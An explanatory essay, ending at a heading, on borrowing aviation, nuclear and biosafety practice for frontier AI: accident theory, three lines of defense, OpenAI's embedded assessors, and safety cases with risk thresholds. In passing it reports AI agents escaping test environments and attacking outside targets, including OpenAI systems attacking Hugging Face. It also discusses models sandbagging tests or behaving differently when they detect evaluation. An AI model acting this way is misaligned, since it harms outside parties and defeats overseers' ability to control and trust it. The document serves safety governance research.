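# Borrowing safety practice from aviation, nuclear power and biosafety for frontier AI

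## What the older industries do, and whether AI is similar enough to copy them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Many governance researchers add that these models may have abilities that could seriously endanger the public, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Since about 2022, scholars, governments and AI companies have proposed managing these models with safety practices from older hazardous industries, including aviation, nuclear power and laboratory biosafety. Some proposals cover how a company works internally, such as dividing risk work among three groups of staff. Others cover the evidence a company should produce before it releases a model. Each proposal can succeed only if the practice also works outside the industry that developed it.

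Aviation regulators certify each type of aircraft before it may carry passengers. The manufacturer has to show, with tests and documents, that the design meets published airworthiness rules. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes the software standard DO-178C, under which developers document a program's whole life cycle and keep it traceable so that the American and European authorities can audit it. After a crash, investigators independent of the manufacturer and the airline reconstruct the causes and publish them. They aim to prevent the next accident rather than assign blame. If one aircraft has a fault, regulators can order repairs on every aircraft of that type.

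A nuclear power plant needs a licence from a national regulator before anyone can build or run it. Its designers put several barriers between the radioactive fuel and the public, an approach called defence in depth. The barriers are metal tubes around the fuel, a steel reactor vessel and a concrete containment building. If one fails, the next should hold, while backup pumps and generators keep the fuel cool. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, attribute the safety of existing reactors to decades of trial and error, shared information, accredited operators, models that predict how a reactor might fail, and extensive oversight.

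Laboratory biosafety uses graded containment. At the lowest of four levels, staff can work at an open bench with microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill. At the highest, for viruses such as Ebola, they work in sealed rooms with filtered air and either wear pressurized suits or handle the virus through gloves fixed to a closed cabinet. The level depends on the organism and on what the staff intend to do with it. A laboratory must have the containment in place before the organism arrives.

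David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company "has thrived by trial and error", an approach he thinks too dangerous for more capable models. He wants leading AI laboratories to adopt the redundant safeguards and slow planning of nuclear plants, so that one person's mistake does not cause a catastrophe. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that AI companies have not learned to work this way but that other people know how. OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems and working more with outside testers. *Former OpenAI Employee Says AI Should Be Regulated Like Nuclear Power Plants* (Chen, 2026) presented the essay as a call for regulation, but according to The News International's *OpenAI safety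 leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson blamed the laboratories' culture and held that new rules and laws would not be enough.

### Whether good management prevents accidents

Robinson assumes that a well-run organization can keep a dangerous technology safe, but researchers who study industrial accidents have debated this for about forty years.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however well people run them. The book grew out of his work on the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The systems he described are complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot understand in time. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that their processes run fast and in a fixed order, with little slack, so a failure spreads before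 anyone can step in. He thought adding safety devices would not solve the problem, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. Nor would better management, in his view, because operators must improvise to handle complexity but follow strict central procedure to handle tight coupling, and an organization cannot easily have them do both.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley doubted that last step. From the 1980s they studied US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a Californian nuclear plant, which all did hazardous work with very few serious accidents. They called these high-reliability organizations. They found that carrier crews did both things Perrow thought incompatible. The crews followed rank in routine work, but during flight operations authority moved to whoever knew most about the problem at hand, and a junior sailor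 could stop a landing. The psychologist Karl Weick later helped turn such observations into general principles. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites three of them as a model for AI researchers: preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, and commitment to resilience.

The accident record does not settle the argument. Serious accidents are rare, so a follower of Perrow can always answer that an organization with a good record has not had its accident yet. The Berkeley group chose organizations with good records, and without a comparison group it is hard to say whether the organizations' habits produced those records. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has criticized both camps. She argues that reliability and safety are different properties, because a system can kill people even when every component does exactly what its designers specified.

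The dispute has practical consequences for AI. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports Matthijs Maas's argument that AI systems fit Perrow's description because they are complex and opaque, they interact very quickly, and their designers pursue safety alongside other goals while racing competitors. If Maas is right, changing the system itself, by making models easier to interpret, keeping them out of critical functions, limiting their autonomy and slowing their interactions, would help more than improving safety culture. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) leans toward the Berkeley view and recommends that AI developers adopt the habits of high-reliability organizations, but it describes these habits as "not a panacea" and calls for further practices to address risks that those organizations never faced.

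### Five conditions that helped

Whichever side is right about the limit, aviation and nuclear power did become much safer over the decades, and they had advantages that a new industry may lack. Five of them matter for anyone who wants to copy the practices:

- A bounded system. Engineers know what the system is for, where it ends and in what surroundings it will operate.
- Known ways of failing. They can list most of the ways in which it could go wrong and trace each from a broken part to its consequences.
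- An operating record. Enough similar systems have run for long enough that people can count failures and learn from them.
- An independent regulator. Someone with expertise, access and the power to say no does not profit from saying yes.
- Agreement on the hazard. The operator, the regulator and the public broadly agree on what harm they are trying to prevent.

The first two are close to the definition of high-reliability engineering. The essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* describes the discipline as knowing exactly what a thing should do in every situation that matters, knowing exactly which situations it will face, and having models that predict the performance of the whole from the tolerances of its components.

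Even an industry with most of these advantages can fail badly. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Verma and Williams point out that planners had settled the height of the seawall and the position of the emergency generators decades earlier, before construction began. The safety regulator belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that Japanese nuclear governance before the accident encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so serious problems persisted despite formal compliance.

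The Boeing 737 MAX is the more troubling case, because aviation comes closest to meeting all five conditions. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each crash, a flight-control program acted on a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The American regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. The program did what its specification required, but the specification was wrong, which is the problem Leveson describes. Following a standard such as DO-178C is a good way to show that software meets its requirements, but a much weaker way to show that the requirements are safe.

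*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) compares the 737 MAX, Three Mile Island and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for *Challenger*. It describes how people depart from a safety rule, see no harm, and come to treat the departure as normal. Barkett and colleagues conclude that an organization can fully comply with its safety processes and still cause a catastrophe, and they see the same pressures in AI companies. The three disasters show that this can happen under a mature regulator, but not how often, because the comparison leaves out organizations that felt the same pressures and had no disaster.

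### Frontier AI measured against them

None of the five conditions fully holds for frontier AI, although some are much further off than others.

An aircraft type has a defined range of speeds, altitudes and loads, whereas a general-purpose AI model has no comparable list of uses, and people keep finding new ones. The EU's AI Act reflects this difference. As Kierans and colleagues explain, it defines "high-risk" systems mainly by their intended use but judges general-purpose models by their capabilities, and it presumes a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The hazard can also begin before a product goes on sale, because companies may run their strongest models internally for long periods, with wide permissions and out of regulators' sight. It is easier to set bounds for one model in one product with a fixed set of tools, or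 for the data centre where training takes place.

Knowledge of how AI models fail is partial but growing. Nobody can yet calculate a model's behaviour from its internal parts, as a structural engineer can for a wing, but some of the older industries' tools don't require this. Kierans and colleagues describe work by Rismani and colleagues, who applied two hazard-analysis methods from aviation and medical devices to machine-learning projects. Failure mode and effects analysis examines how each component could fail and what would follow. System-theoretic process analysis looks for unsafe interactions between people, software and organizations. Both methods found real hazards, and both needed continuous monitoring after release to remain workable. These results are encouraging for finding hazards, but they don't provide the probability of a catastrophe.

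AI also has an operating record, though it mostly covers ordinary failures and goes out of date quickly. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* mentions a series of incidents since the summer of 2026 in which AI agents left their controlled test environments and attacked outside targets. Engineers can learn from these events, as reactor engineers learned from Three Mile Island. Robinson's complaint about trial and error needs qualifying, because reactor safety also came from trial and error. But a lesson from one reactor usually applied to others of similar design for decades, whereas a new AI model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked, in which case the predecessor's clean record is weak evidence that the new model is safe.

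Independent regulation of AI is patchy. Kierans and colleagues complain that the companies themselves, or evaluators they contract, do most of the checking of safety claims. The AI Act does place duties on providers of the largest models, and the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk. Independent regulation is the one condition that a legislature can create directly, and the nuclear industry did not start with it either. Until 1975 a single American agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Verma and Williams warn that regulators without enough legal, financial and organizational separation from an industry tend to end up serving it. They also want regulators to have their own experts, which is hard to arrange while the companies employ so many of the specialists.

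Experts don't agree on the hazard from AI, at least for the worst outcomes. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI safety institute, puts the chance of human extinction from smarter-than-human AI at around 50 percent, but The News International, which reports his figure, says nobody can test such predictions. A nuclear regulator can state its objective as a limit on radiation dose, but an AI regulator has no comparable unit for loss of control over a model, so honest experts can examine the same evidence and disagree about whether there is a hazard to contain.

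### What an analogy can justify

Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) is the fullest survey of this kind of reasoning. She searched two academic databases, the preprint server arXiv and the web for English-language works, using terms such as "nuclear governance" and "arms control" together with "artificial intelligence", and then followed up their reference lists. She kept the 43 works that were mainly about AI risk or governance, drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, engaged with a nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations. Because these criteria favour authors who already found the comparison useful, the survey gives a good picture of what people have tried to learn from it but doesn't reliably measure how often the analogy fails.

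Hatz sorts the works into four groups. Three cover the early years of nuclear technology, international security and strategy, and international institutions and agreements. The remaining group, the one that matters for safety practice, covers domestic regulation and draws on nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance. Works in this group examine the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration as possible blueprints. Several propose a single external body to oversee AI. Others propose that developers show in advance that certain risks stay below a fixed level, propose public oversight of private auditors, or draw on nuclear liability law, which typically makes the operator pay and requires insurance. Hatz calls this group "quite optimistic".

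By her account, critics of the analogy stress that AI is intangible software, that it develops unusually fast, that private companies lead it whereas states led early nuclear work, and that no event like Hiroshima has produced a consensus on the risk. Some of these objections matter less for safety practice than for arms control. Intangible software is a serious obstacle for a foreign inspector, but much less so for a company examining its own models. Private development hardly counts against a comparison with aviation, since private manufacturers build the aircraft. Kierans and colleagues similarly compare AI with civilian reactors instead of weapons, though they grant that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear than those of a meltdown. Speed and the lack of consensus are harder to answer, because they undermine the operating record and the agreement on the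 hazard.

Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without close similarity. It can supply concepts, such as deterrence theory, which strategists adapt to rival AI powers. It can also provide a warning. The Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic energy under international control, failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to lock in American dominance. An analogy can also make ambitious proposals respectable by showing that serious people once considered something similar. Even differences can help, she argues, because they can show that a successful nuclear policy would probably not work for AI.

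This is a good defence of studying nuclear regulation, but it does not justify copying a procedure. Hatz does not claim that it does. She contrasts these uses with "direct policy transfer", which she thinks would demand close similarity. Her examples in the reply come from strategy, diplomacy and arms control, and none come from domestic safety regulation, where authors most want to copy working procedures. Someone who proposes to license AI models as a regulator licenses reactors therefore needs a further argument about licensing.

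Kierans and colleagues distinguish three attitudes to that further argument. Some authors and standards bodies hold that the control structures of safety-critical industries can move to frontier AI with minor adjustments. Researchers such as Rismani try the tools out and see what needs adding. Pluralists, including Kierans and colleagues, match each instrument to the kind of harm it handles best. The pluralist approach fits the uneven results above, because practices differ in which of the five conditions they need. A company can set up an audit unit that reports to its board without first knowing every way its models might fail. It needs people with access and a board that acts on what they find. But a numerical limit on the yearly probability of a catastrophe requires someone to estimate that probability, and they have little to base the estimate on without known ways of failing or a relevant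 operating record.

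## Assigning responsibility for risk inside an AI company

Many large companies divide responsibility for risk using a scheme called the three lines of defense. The people who run a risky activity manage its risks, a second group supports and challenges them, and internal auditors, who are independent of management, check the work of both and report to the board of directors. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how AI companies could use the scheme. It focuses on large technology companies, such as Microsoft and Meta, and what it calls medium-sized research labs, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

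### Who would do what

The first line is the people who build the models. They look for risks, for instance by studying past incidents or working through scenarios. They then estimate how likely and how serious each risk is, partly by testing what the model can do. Finally, they reduce the risks through further training, tighter security or limits on who can use the model, and tell the board how much risk remains.

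The second line supplies expertise that researchers often lack, such as knowledge of the law or of how to test for dangerous abilities. Its staff write policies, train people, give advice and have to speak up when a precaution isn't working. The third line is internal audit. Auditors interview research leads, sit in on development meetings and review the company's safety policies. They may also bring in a red team, people who try to make the model misbehave, to see whether the builders and the risk staff missed anything.

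Suppose a lab wants to know whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The research lead runs the tests and reports that the model could not. The risk team asks whether the testers tried hard enough to get the model to help. The auditor asks whether the risk team has ever tried to delay a release, and what happened.

Schuett would fill the posts differently in the two kinds of company:

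| | Large technology company | Research lab | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line | Managers of individual AI products | Senior researchers who lead projects | The executive in charge of products or research, and through them the board |
| Second line | The existing risk and legal teams, with wider duties | A new risk team, or people in other teams who take on the task, plus the legal team | The chief executive and the board's risk committee, through a chief risk officer |
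| Third line | AI specialists within the existing internal audit team | A new internal audit team, or at least one person | The board's audit committee |

He advises against splitting ultimate responsibility for the first line between executives, because that can dilute it. For a similar reason, he prefers expanding the duties of a large company's existing risk team to creating a separate one for AI, although he grants that such teams mostly worry about lawsuits and reputation. He is also wary of giving second-line duties to safety, ethics or policy teams, whose members rarely think of themselves as risk managers. A lab may find that advice hard to follow if its safety team has most of the relevant expertise.

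### Schuett's case for the scheme

Schuett's first argument is that assigning responsibility systematically should expose gaps, where nobody is responsible for a diffuse risk or two teams each assume that the other has it covered. Auditors can then look for any gaps that remain. Schuett considers the objection that gaps are rare and concern only minor risks, and answers that the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, has numerous entries, some of them classified as moderate or severe. This reply is weak because an incident can also happen when everyone knows who is responsible, and he concedes that no public data connect the incidents to gaps. He also considers the objection that able staff matter more than an organization chart, and replies that a company needs both.

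Schuett puts more weight on the argument that auditors can expose practices that look good on paper but fail in use. For example, a company might rely on a single list of possible risks, or protect a model against accidents without considering that someone might steal it. He accepts that companies already take more care when the stakes are obviously high, but doubts that they do in subtler cases, and points out that Anthropic itself has described how hard it finds evaluating its models. Some companies might say that they already have people who do an auditor's work, but as far as he knows, those people have other main duties and are not independent of management.

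The remaining argument is that the board needs an ally inside the company. It can replace a chief executive who keeps putting profit before safety, but most directors on an audit committee work part-time and depend on executives for information. Schuett thinks outside auditors can help but cannot replace internal ones, because they may lack context, companies may not want to show them sensitive research, and their audits usually capture a single moment. He also acknowledges research from other industries that found internal auditors stepping in too late or siding with the managers they were supposed to check. He attributes these failures to how companies set up the audit unit and whom they hire. That may be right, but it means that creating the unit is little guarantee that it will keep managers in check.

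### A banking practice with little evidence behind it

Schuett describes the three lines as best practice in industries such as finance and aviation, but the history he traces is mainly about banking supervision. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, suggested something similar in 1999. The first explicit mention probably came in 2003, either in a report by the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, or in a paper by the economist Roman Kräussl. The scheme became popular after the 2007–2008 financial crisis, when regulators who had seen banks mismanage their risks began to recommend it. An AI company that adopts it therefore borrows mostly from banks, and cannot cite the safety record of airlines or nuclear plants as evidence for it.

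The scheme is widespread. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals, with 14,518 respondents in 166 countries, 75 percent of those who had heard of the scheme said that their organization followed it. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88 percent had implemented it, and the figure for financial institutions was 96 percent. Both surveys measured adoption, not effectiveness, and the respondents all worked in internal audit, a profession that the scheme supports.

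Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the whole arrangement reduces risk. The closest evidence concerns internal audit alone. A survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany compared audited and unaudited business units within the same company, and managers of the audited units perceived a larger fall in risk. This design removes many differences between firms, but the sample is small, and managers may feel safer after an audit even if the risk hasn't fallen. Other studies link internal audit to stronger controls and to better prevention and detection of fraud. Auditors know how to recognize fraud, but few have experience with dangerous abilities in AI models.

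Schuett gives several reasons for the shortage of evidence. Researchers cannot randomly assign companies to a management structure, every company implements the scheme differently, and most practitioners care more about financial performance. He concludes that companies should ask how to implement the scheme well instead of whether it works. That is sensible advice for a company that has already decided to adopt it, but a regulator considering whether to require it still needs to know whether it works.

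### How three checks can become one

The best-known criticisms also come from finance. Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto, in a 2015 paper for the Bank for International Settlements, argued that banks had rewarded first-line staff for making profits even when this meant taking more risk. Second-line staff often worked too closely with the first line to stay independent, or lacked the skill to challenge it. Boeing's employees were in a similar position when they did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. The same problems could easily arise in an AI lab, where the people who understand a model best are usually the ones who built it and want to release it.

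Howard Davies and Maria Zhivitskaya report a different worry, that three layers of checking create a false sense of security because each group relies on the others. Zhivitskaya also observes that risk staff may not realize they see only what the first line chooses to show them.

Suppose that 1,000 problems arise, and that the builders, the risk team and the auditors each miss 10 percent of the problems they could find. If all three examine everything and their mistakes are unrelated, the builders miss 100 problems, the risk team misses 10 of those, and the auditors miss one of those 10, so the company overlooks 0.1 percent. But if the risk team and the auditors see only what the builders show them, neither can find the 100 problems the builders missed, and the company overlooks about 10 percent.

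Most companies will fall between these extremes. If the risk team and the auditors can inspect half of the work for themselves, and the missed problems are spread evenly, about 50 still get through. Replacing both groups with people who never make mistakes would hardly change that number, because they still couldn't see the other half of the work. A lab may therefore improve oversight more by giving its auditors wider access than by hiring cleverer ones.

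Arndorfer and Minto proposed a fourth line of financial supervisors and external auditors who would work closely with internal audit. Schuett reports the counterargument that more lines would overcomplicate the scheme. An outsider with separate access could find problems that everyone inside has missed, but one who relies on the company's own reports would miss the same problems.

### What companies and the EU have adopted

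When Schuett revised his paper in 2023, large technology companies had internal audit units, though these often neglected harm to society. Research labs usually had none, and few had a dedicated risk team. OpenAI was an exception, with a new Preparedness team that dealt with severe risks from its models. Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw its safety framework. In October 2024 it gave the post to Jared Kaplan, who was also its chief science officer and so, in Schuett's terms, was both running the research and checking its risks.

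The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further towards a formal division of duties. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies that sign the Code to describe in their safety frameworks who is responsible for assessing and reducing large-scale risks. Two of the roles closely match Schuett's second and third lines. Someone in executive management supports and monitors how the company handles risk, and someone else, such as a head of internal audit, assures the board or another suitable independent body that the company is handling it adequately.

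The Code is less strict than Schuett's proposal about who does the auditing. A board sub-committee may replace a head of internal audit, and the supporting unit may be an internal audit function "or equivalent". In small and some mid-sized companies, the board can review the risk work periodically instead. But the chapter also goes beyond the organization chart, requiring boards to ensure that people with risk duties get enough staff, money, information and computing power. Signs of a healthy risk culture include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking and anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. These provisions relate directly to the failures that critics found in banks.

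Signing is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. The Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could start enforcing them only in August 2026, so there has been little time to learn whether the new posts changed any decisions.

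### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company used external testers to check its claims about dangerous abilities and safeguards. In September 2026, after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, chief executive Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Later that month, the company published principles for outside assessors. The principles give OpenAI time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

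OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert human control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and will set its own priorities within agreed limits. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes all four choices but thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

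The assessors will see far more than outsiders normally do. Depending on the project, OpenAI offers them source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models from different stages of training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also lists access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the raw text of the models' reasoning. Transluce says this is still not comparable to an employee's access. It can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

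Critics focus on the limits of the assessors' access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with bad news may not want the company to know about the conversation, which is the problem Zhivitskaya saw in banks. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI fired that autumn, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that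 the company wanted to walk back quietly.

The EU Code defines an independent outsider as someone who has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reaches conclusions free from its control. Transluce takes no payment, so it meets the financial condition. Its operational independence is less clear, since OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and workspace and must approve the staff. Assessors may also hold back without anyone telling them to. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on an earlier pilot, acknowledges that METR challenged relatively few redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment. METR stands by its conclusions but wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

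All four organizations can publish findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential material. Apollo's terms, as quoted by Mowshowitz, let OpenAI remove the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious limit if the most capable models spend months in internal use before release.

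Transluce will, however, give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes about access or redactions directly to that committee. For those six weeks, it will give directors information that has not passed through management, which is part of what Schuett wanted from internal audit. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

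## Writing and judging a safety case for an AI system

Auditors and outside assessors can check a company's reasoning only if the company has written it down. Operators in several older industries do this in a safety case, which sets out step by step why they believe a system is safe enough for a particular use and gives the evidence for each step. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). After accidents in other industries between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics complained that a company could follow every design rule without asking whether the whole system was safe. After one of these accidents, the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform that killed 167 people, Britain required a safety case for every offshore installation.

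Suppose a rule requires a plant to have two cooling pumps. An inspector with a checklist counts the pumps. The writer of a safety case has to explain why two are enough, and so must consider whether one flood could disable both. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies the same distinction to AI companies. A company that shows it followed its safety framework, the company-wide policy for severe risks, has only completed a checklist. For a safety case, it must also show that following the framework keeps the risk acceptably low.

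### The four parts

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. They illustrate these parts with a sketch for an imaginary language model that anyone with a free online account can use, but they don't claim the sketch would be good enough for a real model.

The scope describes the model, its safeguards, who can use it and when the case expires. People often get more out of a model after its release by prompting it better or connecting it to other software, so the sketch includes a margin for a year of such improvements and for some further training. Once these changes use up the margin, the company needs a new case.

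The objective defines "safe enough". In the sketch, the model's chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people must be less than one in ten million (10⁻⁷) per year.

The arguments connect the evidence to the objective. The main claim in the sketch is that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. This claim rests on narrower claims that the model has not crossed certain "red lines", each marking a dangerous ability. The company says how confident it is in each claim.

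The evidence includes a report on how the company looked for risks, advice from the experts who helped set the red lines, test results, and a report from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave. Reviewers assume the model is unsafe until the company convinces them otherwise.

The weakest step in the sketch is from the red lines to the objective. Testers can find that a model gives poor advice on making a pathogen, but they cannot tell from this whether the yearly chance of a catastrophe is one in ten million or one in ten thousand.

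### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and three colleagues, proposes four kinds of argument. The simplest, inability, is that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. Companies can test this fairly directly, but testers may miss some of what a model can do, and a model might deliberately underperform. The argument also weakens as models become more capable.

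If a company's model is capable enough to do serious harm, the company can argue from control, claiming that the safeguards around the model would prevent that harm. Testers then have to attack those safeguards as hard as a hostile model or user would. The company can also argue from trustworthiness, claiming that the model would behave well even if it had the chance to do harm. Good behaviour in tests is only weak support for this claim, because a model that detects a test may behave differently outside it.

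The remaining argument is deference. If AI advisers became more reliable than human experts at judging whether a system is safe, a company could rely on their verdict. But the company would first need another argument for trusting the advisers.

### Thirty million years without a catastrophe

An obvious way to support the 10⁻⁷ objective would be a clean record, but no record could be long enough. Suppose catastrophes happen at a constant average rate of *r* per year. The chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−*rT*). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5 percent:

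e^(−*rT*) = 0.05, so *rT* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/*T*.

If no events occur, the upper bound on the annual rate, at 95 percent confidence, is about three divided by the number of years observed. Ten years without an event rule out rates above roughly 0.3 per year. Lowering the bound to 10⁻⁷ per year would take about 30 million years without an event, during which the model and its surroundings must not change in any way that affects the risk.

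Running many copies at once does not solve the problem, because the objective covers everything the model does in a year across all its copies, and the copies share the same flaws. Aviation has a similar difficulty with its usual target for a catastrophic failure condition, which is one in a billion per flight hour. Demonstrating that by flying would take about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

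Aircraft engineers break a catastrophe into parts they can measure. If each of three hydraulic systems fails once in 1,000 hours, and the failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. An AI company could similarly estimate the chances that someone tries to use its model to build a weapon, that the safeguards fail, that the model's help is good enough, and that the attacker overcomes the remaining obstacles. The evidence would come from records of attempted misuse, testers' attacks on the safeguards, capability tests, and weapons experts. But these chances are not independent. An attacker skilled enough to get past the safeguards is also more likely to succeed afterwards, so multiplying the average chances would underestimate the risk.

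The calculation may also be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that when an argument yields a tiny probability, the chance of a flaw in the argument can matter more than that probability. Suppose a company calculates an annual risk of 10⁻⁷, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that it has made a serious mistake and the true risk is one in 1,000 per year. That possibility alone contributes an annual risk of one in a million, ten times the limit. To show that it meets the objective, the company would need to be more certain of its reasoning than anyone can yet be about frontier AI.

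### Choosing the number

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung account for this uncertainty in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold states the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. They consider risk thresholds more principled than limits on a model's abilities, but harder to check reliably. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help decide which abilities should trigger stronger safeguards, and then base most decisions on tests of those abilities. They think regulators should ultimately set the thresholds, because these determine how much danger the public has to accept.

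Older industries have used different limits on the risk of large accidents, so a safety case for AI has no single number to copy. Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested in 2001 that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site should have a yearly chance below one in 5,000. If the acceptable chance falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for 1,000 deaths is one in 100,000. A stricter Dutch guideline for hazardous plants allowed a chance of one in 100,000 for ten deaths and reduced it with the square of the number killed, which gives one in a billion for 1,000 deaths.

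These limits differ by a factor of 10,000, and 10⁻⁷ lies midway between them on a logarithmic scale. Much of the gap comes from a value judgement, which testing AI models cannot settle, about how much worse it is to lose 1,000 people at once than in many small accidents. A limit for each model also doesn't cap the number of models the public is exposed to. If 100 models each just met the objective, the combined yearly chance would be about one in 100,000.

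### Confirmation bias and the loss of a Nimrod

Safety engineer Nancy Leveson objects to asking engineers to show that a system is safe. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she warned that, because of confirmation bias, people given this task tend to look for evidence that the system is safe and discount evidence that it isn't. She would rather have engineers look for ways the system could cause harm.

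British investigators had recently described such a failure. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably leaked onto a hot-air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that BAE had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and about 30 percent unclassified. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because the type had flown for some 30 years. By the calculation above, even 30 years without an accident would rule out only accident rates higher than about one in ten per year.

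Haddon-Cave blamed the way people had done the work, believing that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger. He suggested the name "risk case" to remind its writers to look for risks. Leveson's explanation seems at least as good, since people who already believe an aircraft is safe are unlikely to search hard for reasons to ground it.

As a remedy, Clymer and colleagues propose having someone write a separate risk case arguing that the AI system is dangerous, so that reviewers can compare it with the safety case. Feakins and colleagues are skeptical, noting that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. A risk case could still be useful alongside a safety case, and it would address Leveson's complaint directly if its author had enough time and access to find real problems.

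Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, worries that writing safety cases has bad "epistemic effects" on people's reasoning, and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that engineers in older industries are supposed to collect evidence about risk throughout a system's development and bring it together in the safety case. This is a fair description of good practice, but a company that begins the safety case just before release, after spending a fortune on the model, already wants to conclude that the model is safe enough to release.

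Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' statements about losing control of their models are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, so organizing outsiders to verify them is premature. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence, as scientists do, and publish as much of it as possible so readers can reach their own conclusions. A safety case could still help by showing which evidence is missing, but not if its claims are as vague as the ones she criticizes.

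Researchers have little evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this, while noting that most practitioners consider them effective.

### Whether AI companies borrowed only the name

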